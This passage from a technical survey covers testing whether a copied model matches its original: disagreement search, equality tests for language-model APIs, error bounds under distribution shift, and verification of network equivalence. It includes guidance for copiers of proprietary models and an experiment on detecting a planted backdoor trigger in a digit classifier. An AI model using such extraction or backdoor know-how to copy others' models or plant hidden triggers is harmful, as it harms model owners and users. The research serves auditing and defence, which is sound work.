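Later work takes a similar approach. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also searches a compressed space, but for errors in one model rather than disagreements between two. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) criticises tools that alter the whole input without knowing which parts affect the decision. It also criticises tools that count active neurons, because the count may have little to do with where the decision changes.

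How many disagreements a query finds depends heavily on how similar the models are.

| Models | Test inputs | Disagreements per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing classifiers trained separately | Ordinary images | About 660 |
| Clothing classifiers trained separately | Adversarial images | About 3,290 |
| Target with an island and a plain diagonal rule | Uniform over the square | 25 |
| Digit classifiers | Adversarial images | 18 |

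The clothing figures come from the experiment by Jagielski and colleagues with different starting weights and data order. The digit figure comes from an experiment by Tian and colleagues, cited by Aghababaeyan and colleagues. An image made to fool one model often fools a similar model in the same way, so it doesn't reveal a disagreement. Directed search becomes worthwhile when the models agree almost everywhere. A surrogate with 93% fidelity hardly needs it, since ordinary test images reveal a disagreement about once in every 15 queries.

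Disagreements are hardest to find when they are rare. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for prompts on which two versions of one language model differed, where the only change was the number format used for the calculations. Random search rarely succeeded, and mutating prompts or combining successful ones helped only a little, because the difference between the versions was essentially constant outside a narrow zone and gave these methods no direction to search in. A method that used gradients from both versions to push one towards an unsafe answer while keeping the other's answer safe did much better. Someone who can only query the original model has gradients for the copy alone, so they cannot use this method directly.

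### What a found disagreement proves

A single input on which the copy and the target give different answers is enough to show that they aren't functionally equivalent. If the target always gives the same answer to the same input, anyone can confirm the disagreement with one query. It doesn't matter how the tester found the input or whether the search was fair.

A counterexample doesn't show how common such errors are. If 4,000 of 10,000 directed queries produce disagreements, that doesn't mean the copy's fidelity is 60%, because the queries were chosen to find disagreements. The tester has to measure the extent of the error separately. If the disagreements fill an isolated region, the tester can locate its edges by bisection and then estimate the share of users' inputs that fall inside it.

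A directed search that finds no disagreements proves much less than the same number of random tests that find none. The $3/n$ bound requires each test to have an independent chance of hitting any error, in proportion to how common that error is, and directed queries don't meet this requirement. A search may use 100,000 queries on similar inputs in one part of the input space and never get near an isolated region where the copy is wrong. The exception is a search that provably covers every possibility, such as the W-method for automata with a known limit on the number of states.

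A tester with a limited number of queries can split them between random tests and directed search. The random tests bound how often the copy errs, while the directed search looks for errors rarer than that bound. Only the random tests should count towards the bound.

### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same language model

Because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt, a *two-sample test* compares collections of replies to check whether they could have come from the same distribution.

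Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts many times to two interfaces and measure how similar the replies are within each collection and between the two. Their similarity score $k$ counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If $y,y'$ are replies from the first interface and $z,z'$ from the second, the distance for a prompt is

$$\mathbb E[k(y,y')]+\mathbb E[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(y,z)].$$

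In the earlier example, the target answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, so two of its own replies match 58% of the time. A surrogate that always answers A matches the target 70% of the time, so its distance is $0.58+1-1.4=0.18$. A surrogate with the target's exact probabilities matches it only 58% of the time, but its distance is $0.58+0.58-1.16=0$. Unlike a simple match rate, the distance therefore favors the more faithful surrogate.

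The measured distance varies by chance, so the tester needs to know how large it could be if the models were the same. One way to find out is to mix the two collections, split them at random many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had compressed or watermarked (subtly altered so that their text is recognisable). With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case. It also detected further training on computer code more than half the time, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Training can therefore cause small changes in a model's replies to inputs very unlike the training data, which helps a tester who doesn't know which inputs to try.

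"Model Equality Testing" tested 31 commercial interfaces for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 didn't match the versions Meta had published. The result could depend on the prompts. For example, one provider's Llama-3.1 8B passed with Wikipedia prompts but failed with programming tasks and general instructions.

A distance of zero doesn't prove that two models have the same distribution of replies, even on the tested prompts. Suppose one model answers AA or BB with equal probability, and another answers AB or BA with equal probability. Two replies match at one position on average, whether they come from the same model or from different ones, so the distance is zero. Yet the two models never give the same reply. A similarity score that counts only identical replies would detect this difference, but it needs far more samples when replies are long.

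These tests check whether the surrogate's probabilities exactly match the target's, which is stricter than most copiers need. A trained surrogate almost never matches exactly, so it will fail with enough samples, however useful it is. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is then more informative than whether the surrogate passes. A pass or fail result is more useful for checking whether the target has changed since the copier recorded its answers. If it has, new disagreements may come from the update, and the surrogate may still match the old version.

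### Newer tests

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an interface with an authentic copy of the model that the tester runs locally. For each prompt, the tester scores one reply from the interface and many local ones, and notes where the interface's reply ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The prompts can look like ordinary use, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise a test and switch to the authentic model.

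Honest providers can fail such tests too, because they choose different sampling settings or add their own system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted two of the tests, one by Gao and colleagues and one by Zhu and colleagues, to tolerate 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With 200 requests, neither test could then detect a provider that answered 10% of requests with a cheaper model.

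The company's own method measures how surprising each reply is under the claimed model. Legitimate settings shift this measure for all the replies together, so the method corrects for a common shift and then counts the replies that are still highly surprising. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with false alarms in at most 6.9% of tests of any ordinary honest provider. But in one setting it never detected an older version of the claimed model, although it detected the same version from another host 69% of the time.

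The simulated provider chose at random which requests to answer with the cheaper model. A provider that switched models only for certain prompts would resemble a target with an island, and 200 requests without those prompts would not reveal the switching.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer tokens by testing prompts on which a model is almost undecided. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but if two tokens are practically tied, tiny differences in the calculation can change which one it gives. The researchers send random short prompts three times each and keep those that produce different answers. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so a few later queries can reveal the change.

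In a benchmark of small changes to nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest competing method that also used only text reached 0.88 for $67 a year. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial interfaces for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had replaced a model with an entirely different one.

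Prompts that produce a tie in one model are hardly more likely than other prompts to produce one in a different model. A copier therefore probably can't find the target's ties by looking for the surrogate's, and has to query the target to find them.

Knowing that two models differ is also much easier than knowing how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) fed the same replies through two models and looked for the tokens on which their probabilities differed most. It divided each difference by the models' combined uncertainty to exclude places where neither model strongly preferred any token. The method requires token probabilities from both models. It found places where the models would continue differently, but most of the differences were low-level and revealed little about how their behavior differed.

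## Estimating disagreement without querying the original again

A copier can lose access to the target model, for instance when the provider closes the account or retires the model. The surrogate may then receive new kinds of input that the target never answered. By comparing a sample of these inputs with the old queries, the copier can sometimes bound how often the surrogate will disagree with the target. People who hold the weights of both models can instead compare the two functions directly.

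### The classical bound

Let $D$ be the distribution of the old queries and $D'$ that of the new inputs. Let $\varepsilon_D$ and $\varepsilon_{D'}$ be the rates at which the surrogate disagrees with the target on each. The copier can estimate $\varepsilon_D$ from held-back queries and wants to know $\varepsilon_{D'}$. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any surrogate in a class $H$,

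$$\varepsilon_{D'}\ \le\ \varepsilon_D+\tfrac12\,d(D,D')+\lambda.$$

The *divergence* $d$ measures how much the shift can change the disagreement between two models in the class:

$$d(D,D')=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[h(x)\neq h'(x)\big]-\Pr_{x\sim D'}\big[h(x)\neq h'(x)\big]\Big|.$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of disagreement rates with the target on $D$ and $D'$ that any single model in $H$ achieves.

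To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. On $D'$, the surrogate can differ from the target only where it differs from $h^*$ or where $h^*$ differs from the target. Moving from $D'$ to $D$ changes the disagreement between the surrogate and $h^*$ by at most $\tfrac12 d$. On $D$, the surrogate and $h^*$ can differ only where at least one of them differs from the target. Adding these rates gives the bound.

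If the target belongs to $H$, $\lambda$ is zero and the copier can estimate everything else in the bound without new answers. The bound can still be very loose. Suppose the target and the surrogate are both thresholds on a line that return "yes" above some point. The queries were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the new inputs are drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6, and the models disagree on 0.1% of $D$. Thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6 disagree on 20% of $D$ and all of $D'$, so $\tfrac12 d$ is 0.8 and the bound is 80.1%. But each new input is five times as likely under $D'$ as under $D$, so the true rate is at most 0.5%. The bound is so much higher because it allows for every pair of thresholds, including pairs that the recorded answers rule out.

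Estimating the divergence from $m$ unanswered inputs of each kind adds another term,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension of the class and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. For thresholds $v$ is 1, so 10,000 inputs of each kind add 19 percentage points at 95% confidence.

If the target lies outside the class, $\lambda$ can be large, and we can't detect this from unanswered inputs. Suppose the class is straight lines and all new inputs come from the island in the unit square. The diagonal rule is wrong on the whole island. A line that passes above the island labels the island correctly but mislabels about 31% of the square. No line has a lower combined error on the two distributions, so $\lambda$ is about 0.31. Adding the other terms raises the bound above 100%, so it gives no information.

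### Training a critic

The copier needs a bound for one surrogate, not for every pair of models in a class. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from the difference between two models' disagreement on the new inputs and on the old ones:

$$\Delta(\hat f,h)=\Pr_{x\sim D'}\big[\hat f(x)\neq h(x)\big]-\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f(x)\neq h(x)\big].$$

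If $h$ is the target $f$, this is exactly how much the surrogate's disagreement rises after the shift, so $\varepsilon_{D'}=\varepsilon_D+\Delta(\hat f,f)$. The copier can't calculate $\Delta(\hat f,f)$ without new answers. Instead, the copier trains a *critic* $h$ to agree with the surrogate on the old inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. The bound is then

$$\varepsilon_{D'}\ \le\ \varepsilon_D+\Delta(\hat f,h)$$

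plus a correction for sample size. It is valid if the target's discrepancy with the surrogate is no larger than the critic's. This must be true if the target is one of the possible critics and training finds the best of them. Otherwise it is an assumption about how the target behaves on the new inputs.

In the threshold example, suppose the surrogate's threshold is 0.5. The best critic has its threshold at 0.4 or 0.6 and disagrees with the surrogate on half of the new inputs and a tenth of the old ones. The bound is 40.1%, which is half the classical bound but still far above 0.5%. The critic can disagree more on the old inputs whenever this increases its disagreement on the new ones by a larger amount, even though the real target agrees with the surrogate on 99.9% of the old inputs.

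The island shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose the surrogate is the diagonal rule and the critics are straight lines.

| New inputs | True disagreement | Bound from the best straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over a square of side 0.1 centred on the island | 25% | about 68% |
| Uniform over the island | 100% | about 69% |

The bound is valid but loose in the first row and wrong in the second. A critic that labels the island "no" has to be a line above it, and such a line also differs from the surrogate on about 31% of the square. Within the square, the real target differs from the surrogate only on the island, so its discrepancy is larger than any line's.

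For image classifiers, Rosenfeld and Garg used simple critics, each a single linear layer trained on either the last internal features or the final scores of the fixed network. They argue that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the old answers implies a low error on the new inputs, the error is probably low, because it could be high only if the true rule were very complicated. This is reasonable for natural shifts, but not for a target whose developer planted a hidden rule.

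The bound was tested on 11 image collections with many kinds of shift, and each classifier's error was measured against correct labels. A copier would use the target's answers in place of those labels. The table compares the critics with two methods that estimate accuracy from the classifier's own confidence. A prediction "holds" if the true error is no higher than predicted.

| Method | Average distance from the true error | Predictions that hold | Predictions that hold, domain-adversarial training |
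|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30.0% | 18.3% |
| Critic on all features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Critic on final scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Critic on final scores, no sample correction | 8.3 points | 75.6% | 41.7% |

The distances are for ordinary training and similar methods. In *domain-adversarial training*, a network is trained to give old and new inputs similar internal features. The similarity makes it harder for a critic to treat the old and new inputs differently, even when the network gets many new inputs wrong, so the bound fails more often.

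The sample correction is about 5 points with 5,000 inputs of each kind and 99% confidence. With 68 new inputs, as in one of the smallest tests, it is about 19 points.

### A better way to train the critic

A critic's disagreement rate is a count that jumps whenever a label changes, so gradient descent can't maximize it directly. Researchers train the critic on a smooth stand-in instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that the stand-ins used by Rosenfeld and Garg and by Ginsberg and colleagues can favor the wrong critic when there are more than two labels. (The "surrogates" in the title are these training losses, not copies of a model.)

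With more than two labels, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss can make the critic's discrepancy too low, and therefore also the bound on the surrogate's error. Suppose a kind of input is 0.8 times as common among the old inputs as among the new ones. The best critic disagrees with the surrogate on it, because this adds more disagreement on the new inputs than on the old. But with $K$ labels, the loss favors agreement whenever the ratio of old to new frequency is above $K/(2K-2)$. For ten labels that threshold is 0.56, so the loss trains the critic to agree on this input. With two labels the threshold is 1, so the loss no longer favors agreement on inputs that are more common among the new ones.

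Let $p$ be the probability the critic gives to the surrogate's label. Marchant and colleagues keep the usual loss $-\log p$ on old inputs and use $-\log(1-p)$ on new ones. Their proof that minimizing this combination always maximizes the true discrepancy appears to need a further condition when there are more than two labels. In the example, the combined loss is lowest at $p=0.44$, however the critic divides the remaining 0.56 among the other nine labels. The critic disagrees with the surrogate, as it should, if one of those labels gets all 0.56, but agrees if they share it equally, because the surrogate's label then has the highest probability.

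The experiments are better evidence for the new loss. In almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model, it gave the largest discrepancy of the losses compared. The true maximum is unknown, but a larger value is always closer to it. The resulting bounds were more reliable than before at most confidence levels. At very high confidence levels, though, the bounds from both losses failed more often than they should have.

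Marchant and colleagues also altered some of the new images to make the true error exceed the bound by as much as possible. The new loss found the largest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases when no images were altered and in all cases when half were.

A critic can also help detect a harmful shift. If it can disagree with a model much more on the new inputs than on fresh inputs of the old kind, the model may be unreliable on the new ones. In a test on heart-disease records with five severity levels, the new loss raised the AUC from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 new patients, and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20.

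### Learners that can reject the new inputs

A critic's bound depends on an assumption about the new inputs that the copier can't check. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid assumptions about the distribution of new inputs by letting the learner refuse to give a guarantee. The learner receives answered inputs from $D$ and unanswered ones from $D'$, and either rejects $D'$ or accepts it and returns a surrogate. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

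- If it accepts, the surrogate disagrees with the target on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of $D'$.
- If $D'$ is the same as $D$, it accepts.

Without the second condition, a learner could always reject and never be wrong.

One method counts how many new inputs fall in the disagreement region, where models that fit all the target's answers so far can still disagree. Suppose a copier knows that the target's boundary is a straight line through the corner (0, 0) of the unit square, and queries have narrowed its slope to between 0.99 and 1.01. The possible lines disagree only in a thin wedge that covers about 1% of the square. The copier has a batch of 3,000 new inputs and tolerates 2% disagreement between the surrogate and the target. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, about 30 fall in the wedge and the copier accepts the batch. If 600 do, the surrogate could be wrong on about 20%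 of the inputs, so the copier rejects the batch, even though the surrogate may be right throughout the wedge.

When the target's boundary can be any line, this method fails if the target gives almost every query the same label, because the queries then don't locate the boundary. For such targets, Klivans and colleagues compare *moments*, the averages of products of a few input features. The first moments are the features' means, and the second describe their spread and correlations. If enough moments of $D$ and $D'$ match, the target must also give almost all of the new inputs that same label.

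Moment matching also works for many other classes. The learner fits a polynomial to the recorded answers and uses its sign as the label. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so if the moments match, its average is nearly the same on old and new inputs. This gives a guarantee for targets that low-degree polynomials bound closely from above and below.

The table gives the running times for several classes, where $n$ is the number of input features.

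| Target | Old inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary through the origin | Any of a broad family of bell-shaped distributions | Polynomial in $n/\varepsilon$ |
| Any flat boundary | Gaussian | $n^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ |
| Decision tree with size $s$ | Uniform random bits | $n^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |
| Region enclosed by $\ell$ flat boundaries | Gaussian or uniform random bits | $n^{\tilde O(\ell^6/\varepsilon^2)}$ |

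The last running time quickly becomes impractical, since $\ell^6$ is already 729 with three boundaries. Having to detect harmful shifts also makes some classes much harder to learn than in ordinary learning. For convex regions, the exponent of the running time then grows roughly with $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$.

Most of these results require the old inputs to follow a particular distribution. This seriously restricts anyone who has to use existing records, but a copier chooses the queries and can draw them from a Gaussian if the target accepts them. That choice helps little with an image classifier, because Gaussian queries look like static, and a learner that compares moments would reject almost any collection of photographs.

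The guarantee also holds only if the target belongs to the assumed class. If all the new inputs come from the island, none falls in the wedge, so the copier accepts them and the surrogate is wrong on every one. Klivans and colleagues extend some of their methods to targets outside the class, but the permitted error then includes a multiple of $\lambda$, the same term as in the classical bound. They prove that no learner can avoid this dependence on $\lambda$.

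### Later forms of testable learning

The early algorithms were allowed to reject after even a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives versions that must also accept small shifts. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) measures a localized form of the classical divergence, which makes it easier to use. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) improves the algorithms for regions with several flat boundaries and proves limits on the speed of certain algorithms.

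*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to networks that return a number. The method covers networks of any fixed depth whose activation functions have bounded slope, and it needs only mild conditions on the old inputs. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and suitable bounded inputs, the running time is polynomial. For a single ReLU neuron, it grows as $2^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so reducing that error from 10% to 1% multiplies the exponent by ten. The paper proves these running times but doesn't test the method on large trained networks.

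Rejecting a whole collection is wasteful if only some of its inputs are doubtful. In *PQ learning*, which Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2020, the learner returns a surrogate and a rule for rejecting individual inputs. The rule may reject at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the old distribution, and at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs may be both accepted and answered wrongly. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that, with no assumptions about either distribution, an efficient method for rejecting collections can be turned into an efficient one for rejecting single inputs. The two tasks are therefore about equally hard, and both appear intractable for flat boundaries when the learner has only random answered examples.

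A copier that can choose its queries avoids this difficulty, even if it makes them all before seeing any new input. Suppose the target returns "yes" when $w\cdot x>0$, where $w$ and $x$ both have length 1. The copier queries inputs drawn from a Gaussian and averages those that get a "yes" to estimate $w$. If the estimate $\hat w$ is within $\gamma/3$ of $w$, then $\hat w\cdot x$ and $w\cdot x$ differ by at most $\gamma/3$ for any input $x$. Any input with $|\hat w\cdot x|\ge 2\gamma/3$ therefore gets the right label, and the copier rejects the rest. If too many old inputs lie near the boundary, the full method first rescales the data to move a good share of them further away, labels those, and repeats on the remainder.

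A copier who expects to lose access should therefore use the remaining queries to locate the target's boundary as precisely as possible. If the target has the assumed form, the copier can later identify safe inputs without new answers.

### Unfamiliar inputs are not always wrong

A simpler tool is a *novelty detector*, which flags inputs that look different from the old queries. It might measure an input's distance to the nearest old query, or use a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. But unfamiliarity isn't the same as disagreement, as four earlier examples show.

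| Input | Far from the queries? | Do target and surrogate agree? |
|---|---|---|
| A point well below the diagonal in the unit square | No | Yes |
| A point on the island, with queries all around it | No | No |
| (2.5, −3.5), when both models are linear and fit the two recorded labels | Yes | Yes |
| 10, for the two ReLU networks queried only between 0 and 2 | Yes | No |

A detector would flag the last two inputs and miss the one on the island.

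Ben-David and colleagues estimate a simple form of divergence by training a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones. Rosenfeld and Garg show why this estimate can be misleading. If a straight line separates the two groups perfectly, the divergence is as large as possible, but the surrogate may still agree with the target on every new input. Its agreement depends on where the target's boundary runs among those inputs, and the classifier never uses the surrogate's answers.

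Failing to find a difference is more informative. If a critic has discrepancy $\Delta$, checking whether it disagrees with the surrogate on each input separates new inputs from old ones with accuracy $(1+\Delta)/2$, so a discrepancy of 0.4 gives 70% accuracy. If no classifier that could detect these disagreements does better than guessing, the shift can't have raised the surrogate's disagreement with the original much. But the surrogate may still make as many mistakes as it did on the old inputs, and a classifier that is too simple can miss the difference. Showing that two distributions are close in every respect is much harder. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan point out that even simple cases need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features.

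### Having both sets of weights doesn't settle equivalence

A company that compresses its own model has the weights of both versions, and an expert comparing a suspected copy with the original might obtain both too. Anyone with both sets of weights can run any number of inputs through the two networks without paying for queries. But Jagielski and colleagues proved that checking whether two networks agree on every input is NP-hard, which means no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

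The proof turns a puzzle about sums into a comparison of two networks. Given a list of whole numbers, can some of them add up to a total $T$? Each input to the networks is 0 or 1 and indicates whether to include one of the numbers, so a weighted sum of the inputs gives the sum $s$ of the chosen numbers. The first network always returns zero. The second returns

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-T+\tfrac12)+\mathrm{ReLU}(s-T-\tfrac12)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-T),$$

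which is ½ when $s=T$ and zero for every other whole number.

With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 14 and a total of 17, the networks differ on exactly one input, the one that selects 3 and 14. With a total of 18, no selection works, so the networks are equivalent. A fast general test of equivalence would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, even one with 60 numbers, which has about $10^{18}$ possible selections. As with the worst cases for querying, this doesn't mean that every pair of networks is hard to compare.

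### Bounding the difference between two networks

*Differential verification* is an attempt to prove that two networks' scores differ by less than a tolerance everywhere in a *box*, a region with a lower and an upper limit for each input feature. *ReluDiff* (2020) introduced a method for tracking the difference between the networks layer by layer.

Suppose one network doubles an input between 0 and 1 and then triples the result, while the other multiplies the same input by 2.01 and then by 3. The first network's output lies between 0 and 6, and the second's lies between 0 and 6.03. Knowing only these ranges, we can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 6.03. If we instead track the difference between the networks at each step, we find that it is at most 0.01 after the first step and 0.03 after the second.

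In general, let $x$ and $x'$ be the values entering a layer in the two networks, with weights $W$ and $W'$ and constants $b$ and $b'$. The difference after the linear part of the layer is

$$W(x-x')+(W-W')x'+(b-b').$$

The difference after each layer is the difference carried forward from earlier layers plus what this layer adds. If corresponding ReLU neurons are both active, the difference passes through unchanged, and if both are inactive, it becomes zero. If a neuron could be active or inactive, the method uses a range wide enough to cover every case. When the final range is too wide, the method splits the input box in half and repeats the calculation on each half.

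Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, tightened these ranges with zonotopes, shapes that record how values depend on the same inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the advantage with two copies of one small network. Tracking their difference gives exactly zero, whereas analyzing the copies separately accumulates approximation errors and can't prove they are equal.

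The method works best when corresponding weights are similar, as they usually are after compression or light retraining. A surrogate trained from different starting weights may compute a similar function with completely different neurons. In that case, $W-W'$ is large in every layer, so tracking the difference helps little.

A small difference in scores also doesn't guarantee the same label, because near the decision boundary even a tiny change can reverse the answer. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference didn't help to prove that two networks always give the same label. They therefore proposed a weaker goal, which requires the second network to give the same label wherever the first has a confidence of at least $c$. At that confidence, the first network's top score leads every other score by at least

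$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c},$$

which is 2.2 for 90%. If the analysis shows that no lead differs between the networks by more than 1.5, the second network's top score still leads by at least 0.7 and the label can't change. This covers large parts of the input space but makes no promise about inputs on which the first network is unsure.

For this goal, their tool, VeryDiff, proved more than four times as many test cases as α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier. It was typically over 300 times faster in tests on compressed networks that classify particle sprays at CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

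Many earlier tools required both networks to have the same layout. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) handles networks with neurons removed by replacing each missing neuron with one that always outputs zero. It also relaxes the guarantee, requiring the scores to be close on a stated share of the box instead of all of it. In one example, using how much the difference varies as well as its largest possible range raises the guaranteed share from 13.9% to 23.6%. Both figures are very cautious, since a direct calculation from the same limits gives 78%.

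The SimCert experiments, which show the current scale of verification, use networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, reading handwritten digits and classifying small CIFAR-10 images. These are far smaller than the 193-million-parameter classifier that Jagielski and colleagues copied, let alone a large language model. If a guarantee for most of a box is enough, random testing is a strong alternative. Someone with both networks can compare them on a million random inputs from the box, and if the labels always match, the disagreement rate there is below about 0.0003% with 95% confidence. Verification is worth the extra computation when the guarantee has to cover every input.

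### Tensor similarity

Some networks are much easier to compare. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose neurons multiply two weighted sums instead of applying a ReLU. Such a network computes polynomials, and two polynomials are equal everywhere exactly when their coefficients match.

For example, a network with one neuron might compute $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$, while another with two neurons computes $x_1\cdot x_1-x_2\cdot x_2$. Their weights look quite different and even differ in number, but both multiply out to $x_1^2-x_2^2$. *Tensor similarity* compares what the weights compute after removing such differences in how they are arranged. For two networks $A$ and $B$, it equals

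$$\frac{\mathbb E[A(x)\cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[\|A(x)\|^2\big]\;\mathbb E\big[\|B(x)\|^2\big]}},$$

where the averages are over Gaussian inputs. The method calculates these averages exactly from the weights, one layer at a time, without running any inputs. The result is 1 only if one network's scores are a positive multiple of the other's at every input, in which case a classifier's labels also match everywhere.

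The researchers tested the measure on a classifier of house-number digits with a backdoor. During part of its training, 10% of the images carried a small black diamond and the label 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. They saved the network many times before and after adding the backdoor and compared every pair of saved versions. The table shows how much more similar versions from the same period were than versions from different periods. A larger gap means a measure separates the two periods more clearly.

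| What the measure compares | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Weights, number by number | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for the digit 9 | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without any images and indicated which digit was affected. One reason may be that this network had a single layer, so its scores were quadratic polynomials. A polynomial can't change in one small region and stay exactly the same everywhere else, so the backdoor had to change the scores at least slightly across the whole input space. Deeper networks compute polynomials of higher degree, which can confine most of a change to a smaller region.

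The test compared versions of one network during continuous training. It doesn't show how similar a separately trained surrogate would be to its target, or how low a score should be to raise suspicion. A score slightly below 1 also doesn't rule out large disagreement on photographs, because the score averages over Gaussian inputs.

The main restriction is that the measure doesn't work for networks with ReLU neurons or standard attention, and most current models use non-polynomial functions like these. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied the measure to a small two-layer language model that they built entirely from multiplications. They argue that such networks can perform about as well as ordinary ones, but someone copying a model can't choose how the target was built.
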